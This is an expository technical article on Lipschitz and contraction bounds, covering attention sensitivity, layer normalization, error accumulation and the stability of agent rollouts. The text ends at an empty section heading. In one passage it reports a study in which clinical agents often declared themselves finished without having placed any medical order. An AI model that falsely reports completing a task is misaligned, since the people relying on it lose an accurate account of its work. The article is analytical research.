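# How much Lipschitz and contraction bounds can say about language model agent behavior

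## The basic ideas of sensitivity bounds and agent rollouts

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves. With a bound of 3, two inputs that are 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart. A function with a bound below one is called a contraction because it brings every pair of inputs closer together. The bound is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who asked under what condition a differential equation has exactly one solution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces his inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series. Machine learning researchers use Lipschitz bounds to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's decision, and control engineers use contractions to prove that a disturbed machine returns to its course.

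A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, writing text and calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Small differences early in a run often grow into different courses of action. A bound on the sensitivity of the neural network, which is a mathematical function, does not directly carry over to the agent's actions. Those actions also depend on how words are chosen from the network's numerical outputs, on the repetition of that choice thousands of times, and on the responses from tools and the rest of the outside world.

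### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and another step that transforms each vector separately. The network then uses the final vector at the last position to compute the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

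A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T = 2$. A program called the sampler draws the next token from these probabilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, describes how two programs generated from the same prompt at a nonzero temperature sometimes differ only in a variable's name and sometimes use entirely different algorithms.

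As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches one. Temperature zero therefore means always choosing that token, which is known as greedy decoding. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the chosen token only if it closes the margin.

The sampler appends the chosen token to the context, the full text that the model receives as input, and the network runs again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats this as a repeated map. If $s_n$ is the context after $n$ tokens, the model draws a token $y_{n+1}$ from the softmax of its logits at $s_n$, and the new context is $s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1})$. The state is the entire context, so it grows at every step and never returns to an earlier value, unlike the states of the pendulums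 and oscillators for which mathematicians developed most of the theory.

### The agent loop

An agent adds an outside world to this process. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a compact description. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$ and generates a response $G_k$, which may contain reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls. The environment returns a result $R_k$, such as the output of a command. The surrounding software, often called a scaffold, appends both to the context, and the next step begins. In symbols, $C_{k+1} = (C_k, G_k, R_k)$. A complete run, or rollout, is then one long sequence that opens with the user's task and continues with each response and its result in turn. (Some scaffolds also shorten or summarize old context. Bjarnason and colleagues used two that only append.)

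A disturbance can therefore enter through the model's own text or through a tool result, and it stays in the context afterwards. A small change in a tool call can also cause a large change in the result. If one letter of a file path is wrong, the tool returns an error message instead of the file, so a one-character difference in $G_k$ can become a difference of several pages in $R_k$.

### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

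To say that two things are close, we must first choose a way to measure distance. For vectors, the usual choice is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. For texts, we can count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For probability distributions, a common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the three-token example, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability by 0.20, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions.

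A function $f$ has the Lipschitz bound $L$ if

$$d(f(x), f(x')) \le L\, d(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. Any larger number is also a valid bound, but a weaker one. Because the inequality must hold for every pair of inputs, the constant describes the worst case, however rare.

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which grows without limit, so $x^2$ has no global constant, but it has a constant of 2 between $-1$ and $1$, where the slope never exceeds 2 in size. The local Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is at or near one input. For a smooth function of many variables, it is calculated from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. A small change in the input changes the output by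 approximately the Jacobian times that change. The local constant at an input is therefore the spectral norm of the Jacobian there, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples horizontal distances and halves vertical ones has spectral norm 3.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the Lipschitz constants of common network parts. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Softmax at temperature one has constant ½, although earlier literature gave it as 1. The constant of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed vector, is the spectral norm of that matrix. Standard attention, like $x^2$, has local constants but no global one.

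### How constants combine

When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply. If $f$ stretches distances by at most 2 and $g$ by at most 3, applying $f$ and then $g$ stretches them by at most 6. When two functions act on the same input and the network adds their outputs, the constants add. This second rule applies to transformers because each layer uses residual connections. A residual block computes an update $\varphi(x)$ and adds it to its input, giving $x + \varphi(x)$. The unchanged input contributes 1, so if $\varphi$ has constant $L$, the bound for the block is $1 + L$.

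The product grows quickly with depth. Thirty residual blocks whose updates each have constant 0.5 get a bound of $1.5^{30}$, about 192,000. The true constant may be far smaller, because the rule assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so their joint constant is 1, but the rule gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. Brau and colleagues describe the product over layers as quick to compute but typically far too pessimistic.

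Even so, a known bound gives something that testing cannot. Suppose the map from input to scores has the bound $L$ in Euclidean distance. An input change of length $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Lr$, and the gap between any two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. If the margin is $M$, then no input change shorter than

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter which score is highest. This is a certificate: a proof, computed for a given model and input, that no change below a stated size alters the decision. A large margin alone proves very little. For one small photograph, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier whose margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture. They also stress that a certificate proves stability and leaves correctness open. If the model is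 confidently wrong about an input, the certificate proves that it stays wrong for every input nearby.

### Contraction and the Lyapunov exponent

When a map with Lipschitz constant $L$ is applied repeatedly, the bound on the distance between two sequences shrinks if $L$ is below 1 and grows if $L$ is above 1. For example, the map $x \mapsto x/2 + 1$ halves the distance between any two numbers. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, the map's only fixed point (a number it leaves unchanged). Stefan Banach stated the general theorem in 1922: a contraction of a complete space (one with no missing limit points) into itself has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map from any start leads to it. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $L$.

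Whether a map is a contraction depends on the distance. The map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(0.5x + 10y,\ 0.5y)$ has a Lipschitz constant of about 10 in ordinary Euclidean distance, because a small change in $y$ produces a large change in $x$. If differences in $y$ count a hundred times as much, the same map has a constant of about 0.55, so it is a contraction. Repeating the map does bring all points together, but the Euclidean gap between two points can first widen a great deal. Such a distance exists under very weak conditions. Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959 that if a map and all its repetitions have the same single fixed point, some distance makes the map a contraction. A proof of contraction in *some* distance is therefore of little use unless we know how that distance relates to differences people care about.

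The Lyapunov exponent measures what happens along an actual path instead of in the worst case. It is the average logarithmic rate per step at which nearby trajectories separate or approach. For $K$ steps with Jacobians $J_0, \ldots, J_{K-1}$, Farid writes it as

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma_{\max}(J_{K-1} \cdots J_0),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the spectral norm. A positive value means that a small perturbation grows exponentially, and one of size $\delta$ reaches size one after about $\log(1/\delta)/\Lambda_K$ steps. With an exponent of 0.1 and a perturbation of one millionth, that takes about 138 steps. If every step has the Lipschitz bound $L$, the exponent cannot exceed $\log L$, but it can lie far below it, so a constant above one permits separation without proving that it occurs. The exponent has a weakness of its own, since it rests on a linear approximation. Oskar Perron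 built an example in 1930 in which the approximation has negative exponents and the real system is unstable. For ordinary token-by-token generation, Farid lists the exponent as still unmeasured.

### How small errors add up

Real systems receive a new disturbance at every step. Let $z_{t+1} = f(z_t)$ be an undisturbed trajectory, and let $\hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t) + \xi_t$ be a disturbed one, where each $\xi_t$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. Write $e_t$ for the distance between them at step $t$. After one more step the distance has two sources. The map stretches the old gap to at most $L e_t$, and the new disturbance adds at most $\varepsilon$:

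$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon.$$

Applying this twice gives $e_2 \le L^2 e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L)$, and applying it $t$ times gives $e_t \le L^t e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L + \cdots + L^{t-1})$. The sum in brackets is a geometric series, so

$$e_t \le L^t e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - L^t}{1 - L} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad e_t \le e_0 + t\varepsilon \quad (L = 1).$$

If the trajectories start together ($e_0 = 0$) and each step adds a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound changes as follows.

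| Constant per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.065 | just under 0.1 | just under 0.1 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| $L = 1.01$ | 0.105 | 1.7 | about 21,000 |
| $L = 1.1$ | 0.16 | about 1,378 | about 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |

At $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1 - L) = 0.1$, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. At $L = 1.1$ the bound reaches 1,378 by step 100, which in most settings is larger than the whole space, so the bound stops being informative well before then. A constant below one is appealing because it turns a limit on the error added at each step into a limit on the total error over a run of any length. In control theory, *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) presents the same benefit as an explicit exponential bound on how far a disturbed system strays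 from its target path.

The inequality is elementary, and its usefulness depends entirely on the value of $L$. Two papers on language models reach a reassuring limit by assuming a value for $L$. *AOI* (2025), on a system of several cooperating agents, uses the recursion with a factor $\alpha$ below one to derive the limit $\varepsilon/(1 - \alpha)$. *Drift No More?* (2025) makes a similar argument for conversations and describes it as "illustrative rather than universal". Neither derivation shows that a real model contracts. An agent's growing context is a further difficulty, because the recursion compares points in one fixed space.

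Measurements on simpler learned systems give a reason for caution. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) studied small networks that predict how a scene or a machine will change. For pairs of starting states, they measured the ratio of the gap after 20 predicted steps to the initial gap, and took the 95th percentile. On videos of moving digits, a training term that rewards agreement over many steps lowered the average of this figure from 4.96 to 1.01, and four of six trained networks ended below one. On a simulated pendulum, where the prediction also depends on an agent's actions, the average fell only from 2.51 to 1.74, and no network ended below one. These ratios come from samples, so they don't establish a worst-case bound.

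Contraction is not always desirable, either. Bhand and Joshi do not claim that it improves planning, and they read their pendulum experiment as evidence against that idea. Contraction may even be harmful, because by Banach's theorem it erases differences between starting points, including useful ones. If the user's request is part of the starting state, an agent that contracted fully would end up in the same state whether the request was to keep a file or to delete it. A useful agent would have to damp the effects of rounding errors and irrelevant wording while preserving the difference between those requests until it acts.

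### Run divergence and behavioral drift

Lipschitz and contraction bounds seem applicable to two phenomena that are easy to confuse, run divergence and behavioral drift. Run divergence occurs when two runs with the same or nearly the same start become different. Behavioral drift occurs when an agent's conduct moves away from its instructions, or from its own earlier conduct, during a run. Measuring divergence takes at least two runs, while drift can be observed in one.

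To measure divergence, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software repair tasks, ten times for each setting, and collected 60,000 rollouts. They compared pairs of runs on the same task and found that the first differing token often lay within the first few percent of the text. Runs still varied at temperature zero, where one model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the tasks across ten nominally identical runs. *Beyond Pass@k* describes greedy decoding as deterministic, which is true of the mathematical rule. On real hardware, however, parallel processing and the grouping of requests change how intermediate results are rounded, and when two logits nearly tie, a rounding difference can change the token.

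*ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for drift, built on 57 long coding sessions that users had agreed to share. It keeps the model fixed, varies only the accumulated session, and then tests the model with unrelated questions. After hours of debugging, a model asked about its favorite programming language could give a markedly different answer from its cautious, impersonal default. Such changes appeared even in frontier models.

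Two coding agents may diverge without drift by writing different programs while both follow every instruction. Drift can also occur without divergence, as when a perfectly repeatable agent stops following a rule at step 300 in every run. A contraction bound on the distance between runs limits divergence. It limits drift only if at least one of the runs is known to behave well throughout, since otherwise the runs may converge on the same bad behavior.

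### What a guarantee has to specify

A claim that an agent is stable means little unless it specifies the disturbance, the distance measure, the time horizon, and which property of the agent's behavior must be preserved.

The disturbance may be a rounding error, a reworded request, a changed tool result or an instruction an attacker has planted in a web page. These differ in size and in who controls them, so a proof that covers rounding errors may be useless against an attacker who can write a whole paragraph. The choice of distance determines which disturbances count as small. Inserting the word "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the meaning of an instruction. A bound on embedding vectors covers that edit only if it allows changes at least as large as the one the edit makes to the vectors.

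The guarantee must state its horizon as a number of steps and define what counts as a step. The rollouts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged about 31 tool calls, but writing each call takes many tokens. A growth factor of 1.01 per step increases the bound by about 36% over 31 steps, but multiplies it by more than a trillion over 3,000 steps. A modest constant per token can therefore give a much worse bound than a similar constant per tool call.

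The property of conduct might be that the tokens stay the same, that the actions stay the same, that the task still succeeds, or that the agent never does some forbidden thing. Requiring identical tokens is the strictest of these, and many harmless differences violate it. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) separates several such properties in clinical agents that ran repeatedly on the same case. Whenever the medical orders differed between runs, the paths to them had differed too, but some agents took different paths and placed the same orders. Other differences mattered a great deal. In 26 groups of repeated runs with Llama-3.1-8B, some runs placed an order and others placed none. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent ended by declaring that it had finished.

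## Why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Any bound on a language model has to start with its layers. Linear layers and the usual activation functions each have a fixed Lipschitz constant, but self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. Over the inputs that occur in practice, its constant is finite but can be very large.

### How attention computes its output

An attention head receives the vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, one for each token in the context. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query $Qx_i$, a key $Kx_i$ and a value $Vx_i$. The head then scores token $j$ for token $i$ by multiplying $i$'s query with $j$'s key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. It divides this dot product by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of coordinates in a query. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights $P_{ij}$ that add up to 1 for each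 $i$, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{(Qx_i)^\top (Kx_j)/\sqrt{k}}}{\sum_l e^{(Qx_i)^\top (Kx_l)/\sqrt{k}}}$$

In a text generator, a mask removes later tokens from these sums, so token $i$ receives information only from tokens 1 to $i$. A layer runs several heads in parallel and uses one more matrix to combine their outputs.

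Because $y_i$ is an average, it can never be larger than the largest value, but it can move quickly from one value to another. Each score is a product of two tokens, so doubling every token quadruples every score. When scores are large, a slight change in one token can shift almost all of the weight.

### The proof, with three tokens

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ all equal 1. The derivative of the output $y_i$ with respect to its own token $x_i$ is then

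$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = P_{ii} + P_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i - y_i) + \sum_j P_{ij}\,(x_j - y_i)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. If $x_i = 0$, all of token $i$'s scores are zero, so every token gets the weight $1/n$, wherever the other tokens lie. The middle term vanishes, and the derivative is $1/n$ plus the ordinary variance of the tokens. Spreading the other tokens further apart raises that variance without limit, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

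For example, take the three tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$. Their variance is $2s^2/3$, so the derivative at the first token is $(2s^2 + 1)/3$. This is 67 at $s = 10$ and 6,667 at $s = 100$.

The slope is this steep only over a short distance. At $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. At 0.05 the output has reached 99.3 and the slope has dropped to about 68, and at 0.1 the slope is below 0.5. The tokens $s$ and $-s$ receive equal weight when the first token is zero, and a tiny change in the first token shifts nearly all the weight to one of them.

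The same argument works for vectors of any dimension and for several heads. Adding fixed offsets to the queries and keys does not generally make self-attention Lipschitz, because some other token then has a query of zero. As a numerical check, Kim and colleagues used an optimizer to search for inputs at which a trained attention layer has a large Jacobian norm, and the norm kept growing for as long as the search ran.

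### What bounded inputs change

Tokens of unlimited size do not occur in a trained model. The vocabulary is finite, so the network starts from a finite set of embeddings. Later layers normalize each vector before or after the attention step. The most common method, layer normalization, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its output has a limited length however large the input was. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the vectors entering attention therefore lie in a ball whose radius $R$ depends only on the parameters of the normalization.

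On such a ball, attention over a fixed number of tokens has a finite Lipschitz constant. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) also sets this out for masked attention and for attention between two texts. But a finite constant guarantees little by itself, because any function defined on finitely many points has one, even a function that assigns opposite answers to two neighboring points. Kim and colleagues likewise warned in 2021 that knowing the constant exists doesn't help if it is huge. It is more useful to know how large the constant becomes for realistic token sizes and context lengths.

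### Growth with length and radius

Castin and colleagues derived the sharpest general answer. For one masked head with $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, and with $A = K^\top Q/\sqrt{k}$, they proved

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\| \left(\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm and the distance between two contexts is the Euclidean distance over all their coordinates. The bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$ with length and like $R^2$ with token size. Without the mask, $4n + 1$ replaces $n + 1$. An earlier bound by Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues set beside this one in their survey, contains the much larger factor $n(n+1)$.

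The square root comes from the case where one token receives nearly all the attention weight of every other token. If its value moves by a distance $\delta$, all $n$ outputs move by about $\delta$, so the Euclidean length of the combined movement is about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$.

For extremely long contexts a different bound takes over. Castin and colleagues treat the context as a distribution of vectors instead of a list, and obtain a limit that does not depend on $n$ at all:

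$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \|V\|\,(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

Both bounds hold at once, so the smaller one counts. With $\|A\| = \|V\| = 1$ they compare as follows.

| Token length $R$ | First bound, 100 tokens | First bound, 10,000 tokens | Second bound, any number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 245 | 30 |
| 3 | 158 | 1,569 | 1.8 billion |
| 10 | 1,741 | 17,322 | about 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

At $R = 3$, the second bound is better only beyond about $10^{16}$ tokens. That bound's exponential growth at least partly reflects how sensitive attention can be. When $n$ grows exponentially with $R^2$, the sensitivity also grows exponentially with $R^2$ for some contexts that have one token at one point and all the others at a second point.

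The $\sqrt{n}$ growth also occurs at ordinary context lengths. Castin and colleagues proved that, when $V$ is the identity, some input has a local Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n \le 1 + e^{2R^2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. They estimated that $R^2\gamma$ is between roughly 100 and 1,000 in the language models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Even at 100, every context of up to $10^{86}$ tokens meets this condition.

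These are worst cases, and the local constant can be much smaller on other inputs. If all $n$ tokens are identical, it is 1 for any $n$. It can also stay bounded as tokens get larger. With $n$ fixed and $R$ growing, in almost every context each token eventually puts all its attention weight on a single token, possibly itself. Small disturbances then no longer change the weights, and the local constant stays below about $\|V\|\sqrt{n}$ however large $R$ is. The exceptions are contexts with exact ties, such as the one with tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$.

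Castin and colleagues computed the local Lipschitz constant of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. On this text, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in BERT and in a version of GPT-2 with random untrained weights. On inputs built to be sensitive, it grew like $\sqrt{n}$. For BERT, these inputs had tokens of the same average size as real ones, so token size does not explain the difference. For the untrained GPT-2, reaching the $\sqrt{n}$ rate required tokens about 3.6 times as large as real ones.

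The gap between the two rates matters for long contexts, since going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies $n^{1/4}$ by about 3 and $\sqrt{n}$ by 10. But $n^{1/4}$ is not a general law for language models. In the trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, because the model's learned position vectors make the size of its tokens vary with the length of the text. The bound still holds there, but its radius changes with $n$. The experiments also stopped at 100 tokens, far short of an agent's context.

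An engineer could reduce the constant to 1 by dividing the output of attention by its bound. Castin and colleagues consider this promising for image models, where the number of tokens is fixed. For text of varying length, they expect that dividing by a bound that holds for any number of tokens would remove most of the layer's usefulness on short inputs. An agent's context grows at every step, so it falls under this harder case.

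### Exact softmax sensitivity and the choice of norm

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ arises because Euclidean distance adds up movements over all tokens. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) instead measures the distance between two contexts by how far the token that moved most has moved. Averaging with fixed weights cannot amplify a disturbance in this norm, because if no value moves by more than $\delta$, no average of the values does either. We then only need to bound how much the weights change, and Emadi found an exact formula for this.

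Suppose a disturbance can move each score up or down by at most a small amount $\delta$. Pick a group $S$ of tokens with total weight $p(S)$, raise the scores in $S$ by $\delta$ and lower all the others by $\delta$. To first order, a token in $S$ with weight $p_i$ gains $2p_i(1 - p(S))\,\delta/\tau$, and a token outside it loses $2p_i\,p(S)\,\delta/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1 in attention. Adding up the sizes of all these changes gives $4p(S)(1 - p(S))\,\delta/\tau$. No other pattern of score changes does more, because the total is a convex function of the pattern and so peaks where every score moves by the full amount. The exact sensitivity is therefore

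$$\frac{\theta(p)}{\tau}, \qquad \theta(p) = 4 \max_S\, p(S)\,(1 - p(S)).$$

The number $\theta$ measures how evenly the weight can be split into two groups. It is 1 if some group holds exactly half the weight, and 0 if a single token holds all of it. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven, but $\theta$ is still 1 because 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If one token holds 0.9 of the weight, $\theta$ falls to 0.36.

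Emadi tested whether attention becomes concentrated enough to make $\theta$ small early in the training of three models with 774 million parameters. The average largest weight in a row of attention weights rose from 0.010 to 0.174, so attention became much more concentrated. Yet the median of $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer and at every point sampled, and only a minority of rows became much less sensitive. For the typical row, then, knowing the actual attention weights improves on the worst case by less than one percent. The runs covered 2,000 training updates, so fully trained models may differ.

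For a whole attention layer with several heads $h$ and output matrix $W^O$, the resulting local bound is

$$\|W^O\| \sum_h \left( \|V_h\| + \frac{\theta_h}{\tau} \cdot \frac{2dB^2}{\sqrt{k}}\, \|Q_h\|\,\|K_h\|\,\|V_h\| \right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a token, $B$ is the largest root-mean-square size of any token's coordinates, and $\theta_h$ is the largest $\theta$ in the head. The number of tokens does not appear in the bound. This helps with text generation because the logits depend only on the final vector at the last position, and a limit on how far each token moves covers that vector. The norm also allows every token in the context to move at once.

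The other causes of a large constant remain. The bound is still quadratic in token size, and with BERT's dimensions ($d = 768$, $k = 64$) and $B = 1$, the factor $2dB^2/\sqrt{k}$ is 192 before the weight matrices are included. Converting back to Euclidean distance can restore the full factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Like the Euclidean bounds, this one compares only contexts of equal length, so it does not cover a disturbance that inserts a word or lengthens a tool result.

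The choice of norm can reverse which attention patterns count as sensitive. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local bound that contains the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian. If attention is spread evenly over 196 tokens, that norm is 1/196, while $\theta$ has its maximum value of 1. They differ because the spectral norm limits the combined Euclidean length of the score changes to 1, whereas Emadi lets each score change by the full amount. The 2025 bound grows faster with sequence length than the $\sqrt{n}$ bound, but it was tighter than earlier bounds in every head and layer of a large image model that divides each picture into 196 tokens.

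### The gain of layer normalization

Normalization keeps the radius $R$ under control, but it can itself amplify small differences. To give every token a similar size, it must enlarge tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal. Kim and colleagues derived the Jacobian and a bound on it proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In Euclidean distance, Emadi shows that the local constant is at most

$$\frac{\max_j |\gamma_j|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} \le \frac{\max_j |\gamma_j|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

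With $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting, layer normalization has a gain of at most 0.1 at a token whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 10. The limit is 95 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and rises to 316 as the deviation approaches zero. For example, layer normalization turns the two-coordinate token $(0.01, -0.01)$ into about $(0.95, -0.95)$. Swapping the two input coordinates flips the sign of each output coordinate, so a change of 0.02 in each input coordinate becomes a change of about 1.9 in each output coordinate. Without $\varepsilon$, layer normalization would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Adding the same number to every coordinate leaves the output unchanged, so the gain in that direction is always zero.

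This gain multiplies the constant of whatever follows. Many current transformers normalize before each of a layer's two steps and then add the result to the unnormalized vector. If $L_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is the constant of the normalization, and $L_{\mathrm{att}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{ff}}$ are those of attention and of the step that transforms each vector separately, Emadi's bound for the layer is

$$(1 + L_{\mathrm{LN}} L_{\mathrm{att}})(1 + L_{\mathrm{LN}} L_{\mathrm{ff}}).$$

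Even if both steps had a constant of only 1, a worst-case gain of 316 at each would give a bound of about 100,000 for a single layer. Tokens whose variance is well above zero stay far below that figure, so estimates for a whole trained network depend heavily on whether they use the worst possible variance or the variance that actually occurs.

### L2 attention, the first replacement

Kim and colleagues also proposed a form of attention that has a finite constant on unbounded inputs. Their L2 attention replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key:

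$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|Qx_i - Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

A token far away now gets an exponentially small weight, which outweighs its large contribution to the variance. For the tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$ with all matrices equal to 1, the derivative at the first token becomes

$$\frac{1 + 4s^2 e^{-s^2}}{1 + 2e^{-s^2}}.$$

It is 1.42 at $s = 1$, never exceeds 1.65, and is almost exactly 1 at $s = 10$, compared with 67 for dot-product attention. The proof requires the query and key matrices to be the same. If they differ, inputs can again make all weights equal while the tokens spread without limit.

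The constant still depends on the sequence length $n$. Kim and colleagues proved a bound that grows like $\log n$ when distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and like $\sqrt{n} \log n$ when distance is Euclidean. A numerical search for sensitive inputs of 100 to 1,000 tokens supported the $\log n$ rate, but suggested that the constant for Euclidean distance may grow more slowly than its bound.

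Dividing L2 attention by its bound turns it into a contraction $f$. The residual block $x + f(x)$ is then invertible, even though its bound is close to 2 and it is not a contraction itself. By Banach's theorem, repeating $x \leftarrow y - f(x)$ recovers the input $x$ from the output $y$. In a test on 64 random tokens, one of them set to zero, this iteration recovered the inputs of L2 attention when the attention output was scaled down far enough, but it failed for dot-product attention.

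Constraining attention reduced accuracy only slightly when Kim and colleagues trained models to predict the next character of English text. With a fixed learning rate, the best dot-product model had a test error (the average negative log-probability of the correct character) of 1.017, the best L2 model 1.008 and the best contractive model 1.029. The contractive model needed 16 layers to reach that error, while the dot-product model needed 8. With only two layers, the contractive model was clearly worse, at 1.246 against 1.061. However, dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting, while both alternatives trained stably with 18. The models were small and the texts short, so the experiment doesn't show how much the constraint would reduce a modern language model's accuracy.

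Later designs try to remove or avoid the dependence on sequence length. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) uses Sinkhorn attention, which rescales the weights to balance both the total each token gives and the total it receives. This prevents any token from dominating all the others and makes the Euclidean bound independent of $n$. In a causally masked text generator, however, exact balance would make every token attend only to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the weight it may receive, so the second token must do the same, and so on. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead keeps the dot product and controls the size of its inputs. Its rescaled attention step has constant 1 as long as the queries, keys and values have norm 1.

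## Estimating the constant of a trained network

The bounds for attention and normalization are formulas that hold for any weights. To find out how sensitive a particular trained network is, we have to estimate its Lipschitz constant from its weights. Over a region such as a ball, this constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input in the region. We can't check every input, so estimation methods compute upper or lower bounds on this maximum.

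A certificate needs an upper bound, which proves that the norm of the network's Jacobian never exceeds a stated value. Measuring the Jacobian at some inputs gives only a lower estimate, because the network may be far more sensitive at inputs that were not measured. But a single measured Jacobian with a norm above 1 proves that the network is not a contraction in Euclidean distance.

### Exact computation

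Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which have slope 1 when on and slope 0 when off. If the two weight matrices are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the Jacobian is $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on. A hundred units can have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, and the constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over all patterns that some input produces. Scaman and Virmaux built matrices for which finding this maximum is the same as maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

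Exact answers are still possible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, introduced an algorithm called LipMIP. It takes a ReLU network with one output and a bounded region of inputs, represents each ReLU's on-off state as an integer variable, and uses a standard solver to find the largest gradient. If stopped early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis considered it unlikely to scale to large image classifiers. They recommended it mainly as a reference for checking faster methods on small networks.

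### The product of layer constants

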